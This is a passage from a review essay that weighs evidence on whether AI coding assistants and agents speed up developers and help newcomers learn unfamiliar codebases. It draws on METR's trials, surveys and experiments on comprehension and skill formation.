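If being new to the code makes everything take five times as long, including the checking, AI slows the newcomer by the same proportion as the maintainer. Newcomers fare better with AI than maintainers only if unfamiliarity slows the work more than it slows prompting and checking. This is plausible for many tasks, because a model responds to a newcomer as quickly as to anyone else and running the existing tests takes no special knowledge. It is less plausible where the correct answer depends on something nobody has written down.

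The Google trial by Paradis and colleagues fits the optimistic view of AI assistants, but its developers started with a few hundred lines of code and so had far less to misunderstand than they would in a project of a million lines.

Even repeating METR's trial with newcomers would not settle whether AI shortens onboarding. Each developer in the trial did some tasks with AI and some without it. Newcomers would carry what they learned on one task over to the next, so nobody could tell whether they had learned it with AI or without it. Assigning AI by person instead of by task would avoid this.

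### Objections to the trial

The most common criticism was that the developers had too little practice with Cursor. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that 56% of the developers had never used it before the trial. Willison guessed that AI tools take longer to master than people expect and that the trial mainly observed developers while they were still learning. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI.

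That last piece of evidence has since weakened. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and counting them among the experienced users moves that group's estimate from about 25% faster to roughly no effect. The developers also showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Denicola, who had hardly used agents before the trial, also doubted that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown, because agent mode was easy to learn.

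Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, argued in a reply Willison published that lack of practice doesn't explain why this result was different, because developers in some earlier studies had no more practice with their tools and still got faster. He added that more than 90% of METR's participants had reasonable experience of prompting language models. He accepted that the trial can't rule out skills that people acquire only after hundreds of hours.

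Rush also pointed out that people who use AI a great deal may become worse at programming without it. AI would then appear to speed them up more, but only because they had become slower without it. The problem would be worse for newcomers who had always worked with AI, since without it they would be doing an unfamiliar kind of work in an unfamiliar codebase.

A more serious limitation is that only 16 developers, all volunteers, did the 246 tasks. METR's main interval mostly reflects variation between tasks. Treating the developers as a random sample as well gives a somewhat wider interval, but it still covers only the uncertainty within this trial. The true effect could be different in a trial with other projects and tools.

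A later reanalysis tried to allow for this. It drew on collections of medical and economic research for estimates of how much results vary between trials, and applied them to METR's result. Depending on the assumptions, the probability that AI slows developers down on average was between 66% and 79%. A new trial in a different setting could plausibly find that tasks take less than half as long with AI, or nearly three times as long. The estimate for METR's own participants fell by only one or two percentage points.

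The width of that range comes mainly from the borrowed figures, because a single trial can't show how much trials differ. Drug trials may be a poor guide to trials of programming tools. Still, the reanalysis rightly treats METR's result as fairly good evidence about these developers on these projects in early 2025, and much weaker evidence about anyone else.

### The rerun in late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. In this trial, 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. Some projects were smaller and less mature than those in the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) described the results as an unreliable guide to the effect of AI.

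METR (2026) estimated that AI changed the time per task by −18% for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the newly recruited developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

| Group | Period | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original developers | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
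| 47 newly recruited developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The newly recruited developers were new to the study but already familiar with their code. They too worked on their own existing projects, and the participants had a median of 10 years' experience. We therefore can't learn anything about onboarding from the difference between the two groups.

METR distrusts the data mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

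The first trial may have had some of this problem too. One of its developers held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, and preferred to submit small, well-defined ones. The problem was much more widespread in the rerun. Holding back such tasks excludes the work on which people expect AI to save the most time, so METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than its estimates.

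The rerun had other problems. Some participants didn't finish tasks when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long tasks took. Some said that the quality of the finished work, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between when AI was allowed and when it wasn't.

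*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to estimate roughly how much the missing tasks might matter. Across the whole sample, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved 25%.

TFD then supposed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones had gains near the top of the observed range. This raised the overall saving to about 20%. That figure is not a best estimate, because TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour large gains, including the one-hour cut-off. The saving could still be higher, because people may not have been willing to submit any tasks comparable to those that would take ten times as long without AI.

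METR believed in early 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but considered its own data very weak evidence of how much. A broader study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), compared 718 companies that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. It also found gains, with both assistants and agents raising coding productivity, but the companies' output rose by less. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

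Chen and Stratton studied whole companies, so the extra reviewing cannot be attributed to newcomers, though much of it probably falls on experienced staff. The 19% slowdown is now best read as a result about early agents, but it is still useful evidence about familiarity and about how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

### What people said about their own productivity in 2026

As trials became harder to run, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. In the results, published that May, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

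The two quantities differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of several days. That is a large speedup, but the dashboard may add little to the project, and the researcher might never have built it by hand. This matters for newcomers because they are still learning which work is worth doing and could use an agent to produce a lot of work that nobody needs.

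METR gives several reasons to doubt the survey answers. In its first trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group surveyed. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier overestimate, but they may also have overcorrected for it or done work that AI helps with less.

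The highest answers also looked doubtful. Seven people said in answer to at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR looked at public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that this had increased the quantity of output more than its value.

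The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average, so few can have been novices, and METR did not ask how long they had worked on their current codebase.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in the first trial were taking longer with AI than without it. Both results could be right, because the respondents were mostly different people and were asked about value rather than time. But the survey can't confirm this, because nobody measured what the respondents produced.

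Results from other surveys have been very unstable. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools did not get worse over that year, but developers may have come to take the help for granted, or Atlassian may have surveyed a different mix of people. A company that surveyed its new hires could have seen a similar fall even if the assistant had shortened onboarding by the same amount in both years.

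## Experiments on people changing code they have never seen

The developers in METR's study all knew their projects well. A few smaller experiments come closer to a newcomer's first days because they asked people to add or fix something in an unfamiliar codebase. Participants mostly worked faster or got further with an assistant, but there is much less evidence that they understood the code better. In most of these experiments, the researchers had also already done part of a newcomer's job by setting up the project or naming the files to edit.

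### Faster work, similar understanding

For *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness*, Shihab, Hundhausen and colleagues (2025) gave ten undergraduates a web application of 3,818 lines. The students had done well in a web development course and had little or no experience with AI assistants. Each student added two features of similar difficulty, a field for entering distances and a way to choose a profile picture, and had up to 30 minutes per feature. They worked on one feature without AI and the other with GitHub Copilot, which by then (the second half of 2024) offered chat as well as code completion.

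Each feature had three steps, and all ten students completed the first. It took them 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 21 without, a reduction of 35%. They also passed more of the 13 automatic tests with Copilot, 6.3 on average against 4.2. Web searching fell from about 14% of their time to 2%.

However, every student first spent up to half an hour working in the same code without Copilot, so some of the gain probably came from practice. The instructions also listed the files to edit, so the students did not have to find where to make a change.

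Some of the students doubted that they had understood what they were adding. One said that Copilot "just kind of gave me the answer." In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested understanding with 15 graduate students, using the same codebase and the same two features. After each feature, the students answered eight questions about the code, such as which files someone would need to change to add an error message, or what would happen if a certain block of code were missing.

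The students again worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but their comprehension scores did not differ significantly with and without it (p = 0.59). The students whose performance improved most with Copilot did not reliably gain more in comprehension. With 15 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

The students in this experiment built the first feature without Copilot and the second with it. Practice alone might have raised their scores slightly on the second test, so the lack of a clear improvement is mildly worrying. But each test had different questions about a different feature, so the earlier practice may not have helped much.

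Qiao and colleagues also found that, after writing code, students with higher comprehension scores went back to look at the code about 4.7 times as often as those with lower scores. Checking may have helped them understand the code, or they may have checked more because they understood enough to know what to look for.

### A larger codebase

Anderson, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT*, used a codebase about nine times as large, with 35,000 lines of TypeScript in 227 files. Their ten participants were advanced students who had all worked as junior developers. They had to repair user registration in a web application, which required three new functions and changes to existing code, spread over five files. They received instructions with background and links to the relevant files, as a new colleague might from a team lead.

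The researchers randomly assigned five people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside web searches, while the other five had only the web. Sessions lasted up to three hours and took place between February and May 2025. ChatGPT ran in a separate window, so it had only the code and errors that participants gave it.

Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the task, compared with one of the five without it. The researchers also rated everyone's comprehension from their answers to questions and a sketch of how the system fitted together.

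| Group | Years in industry | Finished | Minutes on task | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 | Yes | 48 | High |
| ChatGPT | 5 | Yes | 137 | Medium |
| ChatGPT | 4 | Yes | 75 | Medium |
| ChatGPT | 1 | No | 121 | Medium |
| ChatGPT | 1 | No | 117 | Low |
| Web only | 1.8 | Yes | 29 | High |
| Web only | 2 | No | 139 | Medium |
| Web only | 1.3 | No | 131 | Medium |
| Web only | 1 | No | 121 | Medium |
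| Web only | 0.7 | No | 74 | Low |

The difference in success is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped. If it had no effect and the same four people would have finished in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. The groups were also unequal in experience. The three people who finished with ChatGPT had four, five and eight years in industry, and nobody else had more than two. Anderson and colleagues say that ten people are too few to attribute the higher success rate to the AI.

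Each group had one person with a high comprehension score, three with medium scores and one with a low score. Both people with high scores finished and both with low scores failed. The groups differed only among people with medium scores, where two of the three with ChatGPT finished and none of the three without it did. ChatGPT may have let people who partly understood the code complete the task. If so, a newcomer's first accepted change is weaker evidence of how well they understand the code than it used to be. But the two people with medium scores who finished had four and five years of experience, which could equally explain their success.

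### How people got stuck

Nine of the ten participants got stuck at least once, and Anderson and colleagues identified seven causes.

| Cause | Example | Had ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little understanding to make a plan | Kept searching for examples of a function by its name, and gave up only 40 minutes into the session | No |
| A mistaken understanding | Misunderstood how the web page connected to the other code, and never finished | Yes |
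| A flawed plan | Followed a plan made with ChatGPT until the code editor flagged an error | Yes |
| Knowing what to do but not how | Spent 30 minutes looking up how to add a user to the database, then skipped that step | No |
| A mistake in carrying out a good plan | Made all the changes, but one faulty database call caused an error | Yes |
| Failing to step back | Never questioned a wrong idea of how the application was organised | No |
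| Confusion about a result | Kept rerunning the program before noticing that an identifier was missing | Yes |

ChatGPT was most useful when someone gave it a precise problem. The participant with the faulty database call pasted in the error message, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the user being added already existed. The participant did not believe this at first, but checked by printing what the program was doing and then fixed the code. Another participant misread good advice and changed the wrong function. ChatGPT kept giving the same advice until the participant saw the mistake.

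ChatGPT was much less useful when the prompt contained a false assumption. The participant who misunderstood the web page described the system wrongly to ChatGPT, and its answers relied on that description. In another case the mistake began with ChatGPT, which misidentified a piece of pasted code and recommended calling it directly. The participant did so and considered that part finished. The error appeared only during testing, and the participant lost about an hour to it. They asked for help in several ways but never questioned the assumption behind the original change.

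A third participant left some of the project's data definitions out of the prompt, and ChatGPT suggested changing the wrong one. The participant looked at the code before making the change, supplied the missing definitions and eventually got a correct answer. Newcomers are especially prone to this kind of error because they often don't know which file is missing from the prompt. An agent that can search the whole codebase would probably have found the definitions, but it is less clear that it would challenge a false belief its user stated as fact.

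How people divided the work with ChatGPT may also have mattered. The participant who handed over most of the coding did not finish. Two of the three who succeeded used ChatGPT for suggestions but wrote the code themselves. These are only a few people, and the successful ones were more experienced, but in the study by Shihab and colleagues, students who passed fewer tests similarly spent more of their coding time pasting whole answers from Copilot's chat.

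The fastest participant had no AI and made only two web searches. This person began by trying out the application and tracing what happened when someone registered. They could later work out what an unfamiliar piece of TypeScript had to return because they already knew where the data was going. Both groups spent about two-thirds of their time trying to understand the code and roughly a quarter changing it, so ChatGPT did not noticeably reduce the share of time spent understanding it.

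### Professionals on an unfamiliar stack

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran a larger experiment with 151 people, 95% of them professional developers, between October 2024 and January 2025. The participants were new to the codebase, a recipe-search application with about 2,500 lines of Java. Many had long careers but were new to Java or had not used it for years, and some had never worked with the project's frameworks.

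In the first phase, 39 people added a feature with AI assistants, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 did so without. The AI group's median time was 30.7% shorter. Borg and colleagues estimated a larger effect, about 56%, for people who habitually programmed with AI.

The groups behind these figures were not randomly assigned. The AI group consisted almost entirely of people who already preferred to work with assistants, and they may have differed from the others in many other ways. The AI group also included more Java beginners, which would tend to hide any gain from AI. The times are imprecise because about half of all participants took breaks or worked over several sittings, and most of those estimated their hours afterwards. Only about a third of the people invited submitted a working solution. The results exclude the rest, including some who tried and gave up, although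 they are especially relevant to onboarding.

The participants' comments are more informative about onboarding than their task times. Eight people said AI had helped them learn the stack or find their way around the project. Two used it only for that and then wrote all the new code by hand. One experienced developer had Copilot translate ideas from familiar frameworks into their Java equivalents. An outsider or a skilled newcomer could use this kind of help, but it depends on what the person already knows. Participants complained more about debugging, and one lost time when Copilot pointed to the wrong problem.

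Participants also made 25 comments about trouble with set-up, such as Java versions, editor settings and database versions. Only one came from someone using AI, although AI users were about a quarter of all participants. The questionnaire did not ask about set-up, so this only hints that AI users had less trouble with it. It is still interesting because open-source newcomers reported set-up more than any other barrier in the work of Steinmacher and colleagues.

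The second phase was a randomised trial in which another 75 developers each had to extend a first-phase solution without AI. They were randomly assigned solutions written with or without an AI assistant. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for code written with AI. Automatic measures of code quality were very similar in the two groups.

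The trial found no sign that one newcomer's use of AI makes the code harder for the next to work with. But it could have detected only a large effect, because it recruited 75 people instead of the planned 128. Every solution also had to pass a set of tests before someone else took it over, so the trial did not measure the effort of reviewing weaker ones.

### Tools built to explain code

General-purpose assistants can explain code, but people trying to finish a task may not ask them to. Some tools are built mainly to explain code. Nam, Macvean and colleagues (2024) introduced one called GILT in *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding*. It explains code that a programmer selects in the editor, without requiring a detailed prompt. Qiao and colleagues point out that good explanations from such tools are not evidence that people using an ordinary assistant will ask for explanations or learn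 from them.

To get a passage explained, a newcomer also has to know which passage to select. One remedy is a retrieval tool, which typically splits a repository's code and documents into short passages, finds the ones most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. The newcomer no longer has to know which files to paste in, which would have helped the participant who left out the data definitions. Kara and colleagues describe one such tool, Onboarding Buddy, a code editor add-on meant to guide newcomers with little human involvement. They also mention OSSerCopilot, a proposed AI mentor for people joining open-source projects.

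They object that these mentors wait for questions. Four of the five learners at Beko said that not knowing what to ask had kept them from seeking help. A machine might spare learners the embarrassment of interrupting a colleague, but they would still need to know what to ask.

Code tours guide a newcomer through code along a set route. They predate language models. Google used guided walks through real source code to train new engineers, and Microsoft released a popular extension for making tours. With Beko's tool, LACY, an expert chooses the files and states what the tour should teach. A language model then drafts an explanation for each step and some quiz questions. The expert corrects the draft and adds information unavailable to the model, such as the reasons for a design. LACY can also make a tour from a recording of an expert explaining code to a colleague, and learners can have the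 AI generate one without an expert.

In the trial at Beko, on a finance system of more than 30,000 lines, learners spent about 25 minutes on the expert-guided tours and 35 on the AI-only ones, even though the guided tours had three to five more steps. Quiz scores strongly favoured the guided tours, but a second expert's blind ratings barely favoured them. Learners agreed only mildly that an expert's input made a tour more valuable (3.4 out of 5 on average). Kara and colleagues conclude that learners can't reliably tell when an AI-only explanation has left something out. That is possible, but the blind ratings suggest that the AI-only tours may not have left much out.

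The trial compared two kinds of AI-assisted tour, so it cannot show whether either is better than a colleague's explanation. Based on its figures, a tour might save experts time if more than one newcomer uses it. An expert needed about 30 minutes to make a tour, while a typical live walkthrough takes 20. The expert's time per learner falls to 15 minutes if two people use the tour and to 5 if six do.

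But walkthroughs are probably a small part of the total. Even 10 hours, the lowest figure Beko's senior developers gave for each new hire, would be enough for 30 walkthroughs. To save much of that time, tours would also have to reduce the number of questions newcomers ask. All five learners expected to ask fewer, but nobody counted their questions. Tours also need updating when the code changes, which was a minor problem for an old finance system but could be a serious one for a project under active development.

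### Agents and unwritten knowledge

None of these experiments followed anyone beyond one or two short tasks, and most participants worked for no more than a few hours, so the experiments cover the beginning of onboarding at best. They mostly tested code completion and chat, and *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes studies of people working with agents as "emerging but sparse."

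The tools have changed a great deal since these experiments. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) reports that the best agents now resolve about four in five real issues from established projects. An agent might well repair a registration feature like the one in the ChatGPT experiment, even if its user understood very little of the code.

In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use an AI agent to work on open issues in projects they had already contributed to, so the participants were not newcomers. The developers used Cursor's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in sessions of about an hour, on a computer where the researchers had already set up the project. They resolved 16 of 29 issues, not counting four that they dropped for unrelated reasons. The study had no comparison group without AI.

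Developers who split an issue into smaller steps resolved 83% of their issues, compared with 38% for those who gave the agent the whole description at once. Developers also resolved 14 of the 22 issues where they told the agent things it could not have learned from the issue or the test results, such as the project's usual way of specifying version numbers, compared with 2 of the 7 where they did not. The issues may have differed in difficulty, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the numbers are too small for firm conclusions.

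People who knew the project better supplied this knowledge more often. Developers with more than ten recent commits included it in 70% of their requests for code changes, while the others did so in 48%. Kara and colleagues cite these figures as a sign that AI tools help people who already understand a codebase more than they help people still learning it.

The figures support that conclusion only indirectly. They measure what developers told the agent, not how much it helped them, and even the less active group had worked on the code before. The argument is still plausible, because a newcomer can learn to split up a task but can't tell an agent about a convention they have never heard of. In one session, a developer realised that the tests were failing only because they took too long to run, while the agent kept waiting for them to finish. In another, a developer became suspicious when the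 agent's explanation of the code seemed to contradict a maintainer's comments on the issue. A newcomer might have missed both signs, though better agents may need less of this help.

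## What people have learned once the assistant is taken away

A newcomer has to know something about the code to notice that an agent has gone wrong. In the small experiments on existing code, comprehension scores were similar with and without an assistant. In several other experiments, people practised new material with AI and were then tested without it. Most of these found that the AI users had learned less, but how much they learned depended heavily on what they asked the AI to do.

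### Learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time. None had used Trio before, but all of them wrote Python at least weekly, and more than half had been coding for seven years or more. They were newcomers to the library rather than novices. (A summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, calls them mostly junior, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.)

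Twenty-six randomly chosen participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. Participants were told to work as fast as possible, but they knew a quiz would follow. It had 14 questions on the ideas behind the tasks, and nobody could use AI for it.

The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged about 65% (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but their reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15 percentage points. The AI group spent about 23 minutes on the tasks and the other group about 25, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.39). Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the time limit may have hidden part of a speed advantage.

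In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI users were clearly faster. Several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added syntax hints for the main trial, where most of the speed advantage disappeared. The assistant seems to have saved time mainly by supplying general knowledge of Python, which a skilled newcomer would usually already have. AI users did worse on the quiz in the pilot too.

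The gap in the main trial was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. This pattern is only suggestive, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown in advance and dividing 14 questions into types leaves few of each. A plausible reason for it is that the typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into only one. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and people who fixed them by themselves were practising what the quiz tested.

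Tom Smykowski, a critic quoted by InfoQ, objected that the trial measured how people learn new libraries, not how AI affects programmers in general. That is true, but it makes the trial more relevant to onboarding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) counts professionals learning an unfamiliar library as still forming their skills in that area, however expert they are elsewhere. The trial differs from most onboarding in that its library, Trio, has public documentation, so the model could explain it well.

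### Ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
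| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%. The other 12 averaged about 69%, slightly more than the people who had no AI. The researchers randomised only access to the assistant, and participants chose how to use it, so this difference does not show that asking for explanations prevents the harm to learning. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, the trial measures the average effect of AI, while the comparison between patterns of use is descriptive. People who already half understood this kind of programming may have asked about concepts because they knew what to ask, and those who kept asking for fixes may have been struggling from the start. The highest score also comes from only two people.

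Pasting the AI's code was faster than typing it out, but quiz scores were about the same. This suggests that the typing itself taught people little.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern from a much larger set of experiments. They recruited 1,222 people online and gave some of them GPT-5 for short exercises, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Among the AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Those who had mainly asked for answers also skipped more problems.

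These people had also chosen how to use the AI. They had scored about equally well on a pretest, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation, but the pretest had only three easy problems.

### A plain chatbot and a tutor

A trial in a Turkish high school came closer to testing the way people use AI, because it randomised the kind of assistant. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand mathematics students in autumn 2023. Some classes practised with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version, and some with only their notes and textbook. The tutor had hidden instructions to give hints without giving away the answer, along with the correct solution to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make. After practising, all the students sat an exam on very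 similar problems without help.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Each AI group's score is the notes-and-textbook average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool. The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 17%, which is only about five points out of 100 because scores were low to begin with. This is a much smaller loss than the "17%" in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The tutor neither lowered nor raised exam scores, even though students scored more than twice as high when practicing with it.

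Both tools also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not in the exam. The trials that compared how much different programmers gained from AI mostly measured them while they still had the tool. Even where novices gained most, they may have been no closer to experts in what they knew. There is some contrary evidence from customer support, where workers became faster even during AI outages.

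The students misjudged how the assistants had affected their learning. Those with the chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor believed it had improved their exam results. A new hire's own opinion is therefore weak evidence of learning as well as of speed.

Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the right answers and withheld them. The chatbot was correct only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues think its errors were not the main cause of the harm. Errors on a practice problem badly hurt students' scores on that problem but had little clear effect on the matching exam problem. The most common message to the chatbot was a request for the answer, which fits the researchers' view that students leaned on it instead of working the problems out.

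### Learning less or forgetting faster

In an experiment reported in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) measured what computer science students at the University of New South Wales still knew two days after writing three short programs in C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 had used ChatGPT-4.5 and 26 had used Google with its AI features turned off.

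| Measure | ChatGPT | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Time on the tasks | 16.4 minutes | 24.1 minutes |
| Share of the code they considered their own | 45% | 81% |

Students in the ChatGPT group were already behind the others when the session ended, and the gap barely changed over two days, so they had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. After 48 hours, 12 of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

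The students without AI also spent almost 50% longer on the work, which may explain part of the difference. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for time because the tool itself had shortened it. That is the right choice for estimating the tool's overall effect, but the experiment did not test what happens if newcomers spend the time they save studying the code, which a manager would also want to know. The quiz covered both general programming concepts and details of the students' own solutions, and forgetting an exact line matters much less than forgetting why it was there.

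### Experiments that found no loss

Learning did not always suffer. *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), a large study of programming students by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, reports that AI improved performance on the task without a significant difference in conceptual understanding. Bergh and Vassar describe an earlier experiment in which an AI code generator improved the work of beginners learning Python but had no significant effect on what they retained a week later.

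*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped undergraduates learn an unfamiliar topic. Students studied the topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without AI, and then all took a test without it. Those who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They had also spent less time writing and more time reading and looking for information. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

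The results may differ because AI freed time for studying the topic in the essay experiment, while in the Trio trial it spared people some of the errors and repairs through which they would have learned the library. AI could have either effect for someone joining a codebase. An assistant that finds and explains the relevant files leaves more time for studying the code, but one that makes the change may leave the newcomer with little reason to read any of it.

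### Short sessions, weak incentives and chat tools

Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that their trial lasted about an hour, while people build real skills over months. Early losses might disappear as newcomers keep working with the same code, but longer-term school records give little reason to expect this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined years of mathematics records and found that after ChatGPT's release, students' supervised scores on word problems fell, while their unsupervised scores seemed to improve. Because the study compares results over time, other changes in schooling may have contributed.

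The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students which found that AI makes homework a poorer sign of learning. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher scores tended to do worse on exams. Overall, homework scores rose by 18% and exam results fell by 20%, according to *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* (Rogelberg, 2026). Homework differs from a job, though, because a student may never need a topic again after the exam, while a developer who doesn't understand a module may have to fix it next month.

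Participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat $150 and most would probably never use the library again. A new employee who expects to maintain the code has more to gain by understanding it. Incentives may reduce the problem, but they did not prevent it in the Turkish school. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades there, and those with the plain chatbot still did worse in the exam.

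Another objection is that these trials tested chat assistants, while many developers now use agents. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more, since people would have less to do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who built a small web game. Half, chosen at random, had an agent that edited their code. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

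People who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features using only the restricted chatbot, the agent users did about as well as the others. They had better code to start from but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, so a current one would probably write even better code, but it is less clear that its users would understand more of it.

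Students with stronger web skills did better on the first task if they had the chatbot, but not if they had the agent. Nearly everyone with the agent did well, which is further evidence that a newcomer's first changes have become a poor guide to what they understand.

### When the assistant is always there

One objection to testing people without the assistant is that unaided knowledge may no longer matter much. Few developers know how their compiler works, and they manage because it is nearly always right. If an assistant is always available and just as reliable, a test without it measures how people perform in a situation they seldom face.

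The school trial roughly tests this reply, because students had the chatbot throughout their practice and it was often wrong. On problems it always got right, the chatbot raised practice scores by an estimated 36 points out of 100. On problems where its reasoning was always faulty, the same estimates imply that students scored about 9 points lower than they would have with only their notes, and many evidently did not notice the errors. These were school students using a 2023 model, and the figures come from a fitted line. Still, access to the chatbot did not make up for being unable to check its answers.

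A newcomer's poor understanding of the code does more harm when the assistant is wrong more often. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes and 10 contain an error (these figures are invented). A newcomer who understands the code misses four of the errors, while one who doesn't misses seven. If a better agent made only two errors in 100 changes, even the second newcomer would miss at most two. Improving agents could therefore reduce uncaught errors faster than poor understanding adds them.

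But the errors that remain may be harder to catch. Tests and a second AI reviewer can find many ordinary bugs, but they are less likely to find a change that works yet breaks an unwritten agreement. A person has to recognise that kind of error before knowing to ask about it. The debugging result in the Trio trial is therefore worrying, though tentative, because the people who had used AI were weakest at debugging, which they would need to supervise the AI.

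None of these experiments tested that skill directly. Shen and Tamkin's quiz measured debugging without AI, and someone who scores badly on it might still do well when they can ask an assistant questions. A better test would give newcomers AI-written changes with planted errors, let them use any tools, and count the errors they caught.

A newcomer who makes one small fix to a library and never returns loses little by not understanding the code, but one who will review other people's changes or repair the system when it fails loses much more.

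### Practices for onboarding

Reading an AI's explanations of its code may not be enough to learn from it. In *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code*, Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 82 fairly new programmers to different ways of working with AI-written code. Those who received the code with a full explanation averaged 31.5% on later tasks without AI. Those who had to say what each step should do before seeing the code for it averaged 58.3%. Those who traced the program and predicted its values averaged 54.1%, as did those who put scrambled lines back in order.

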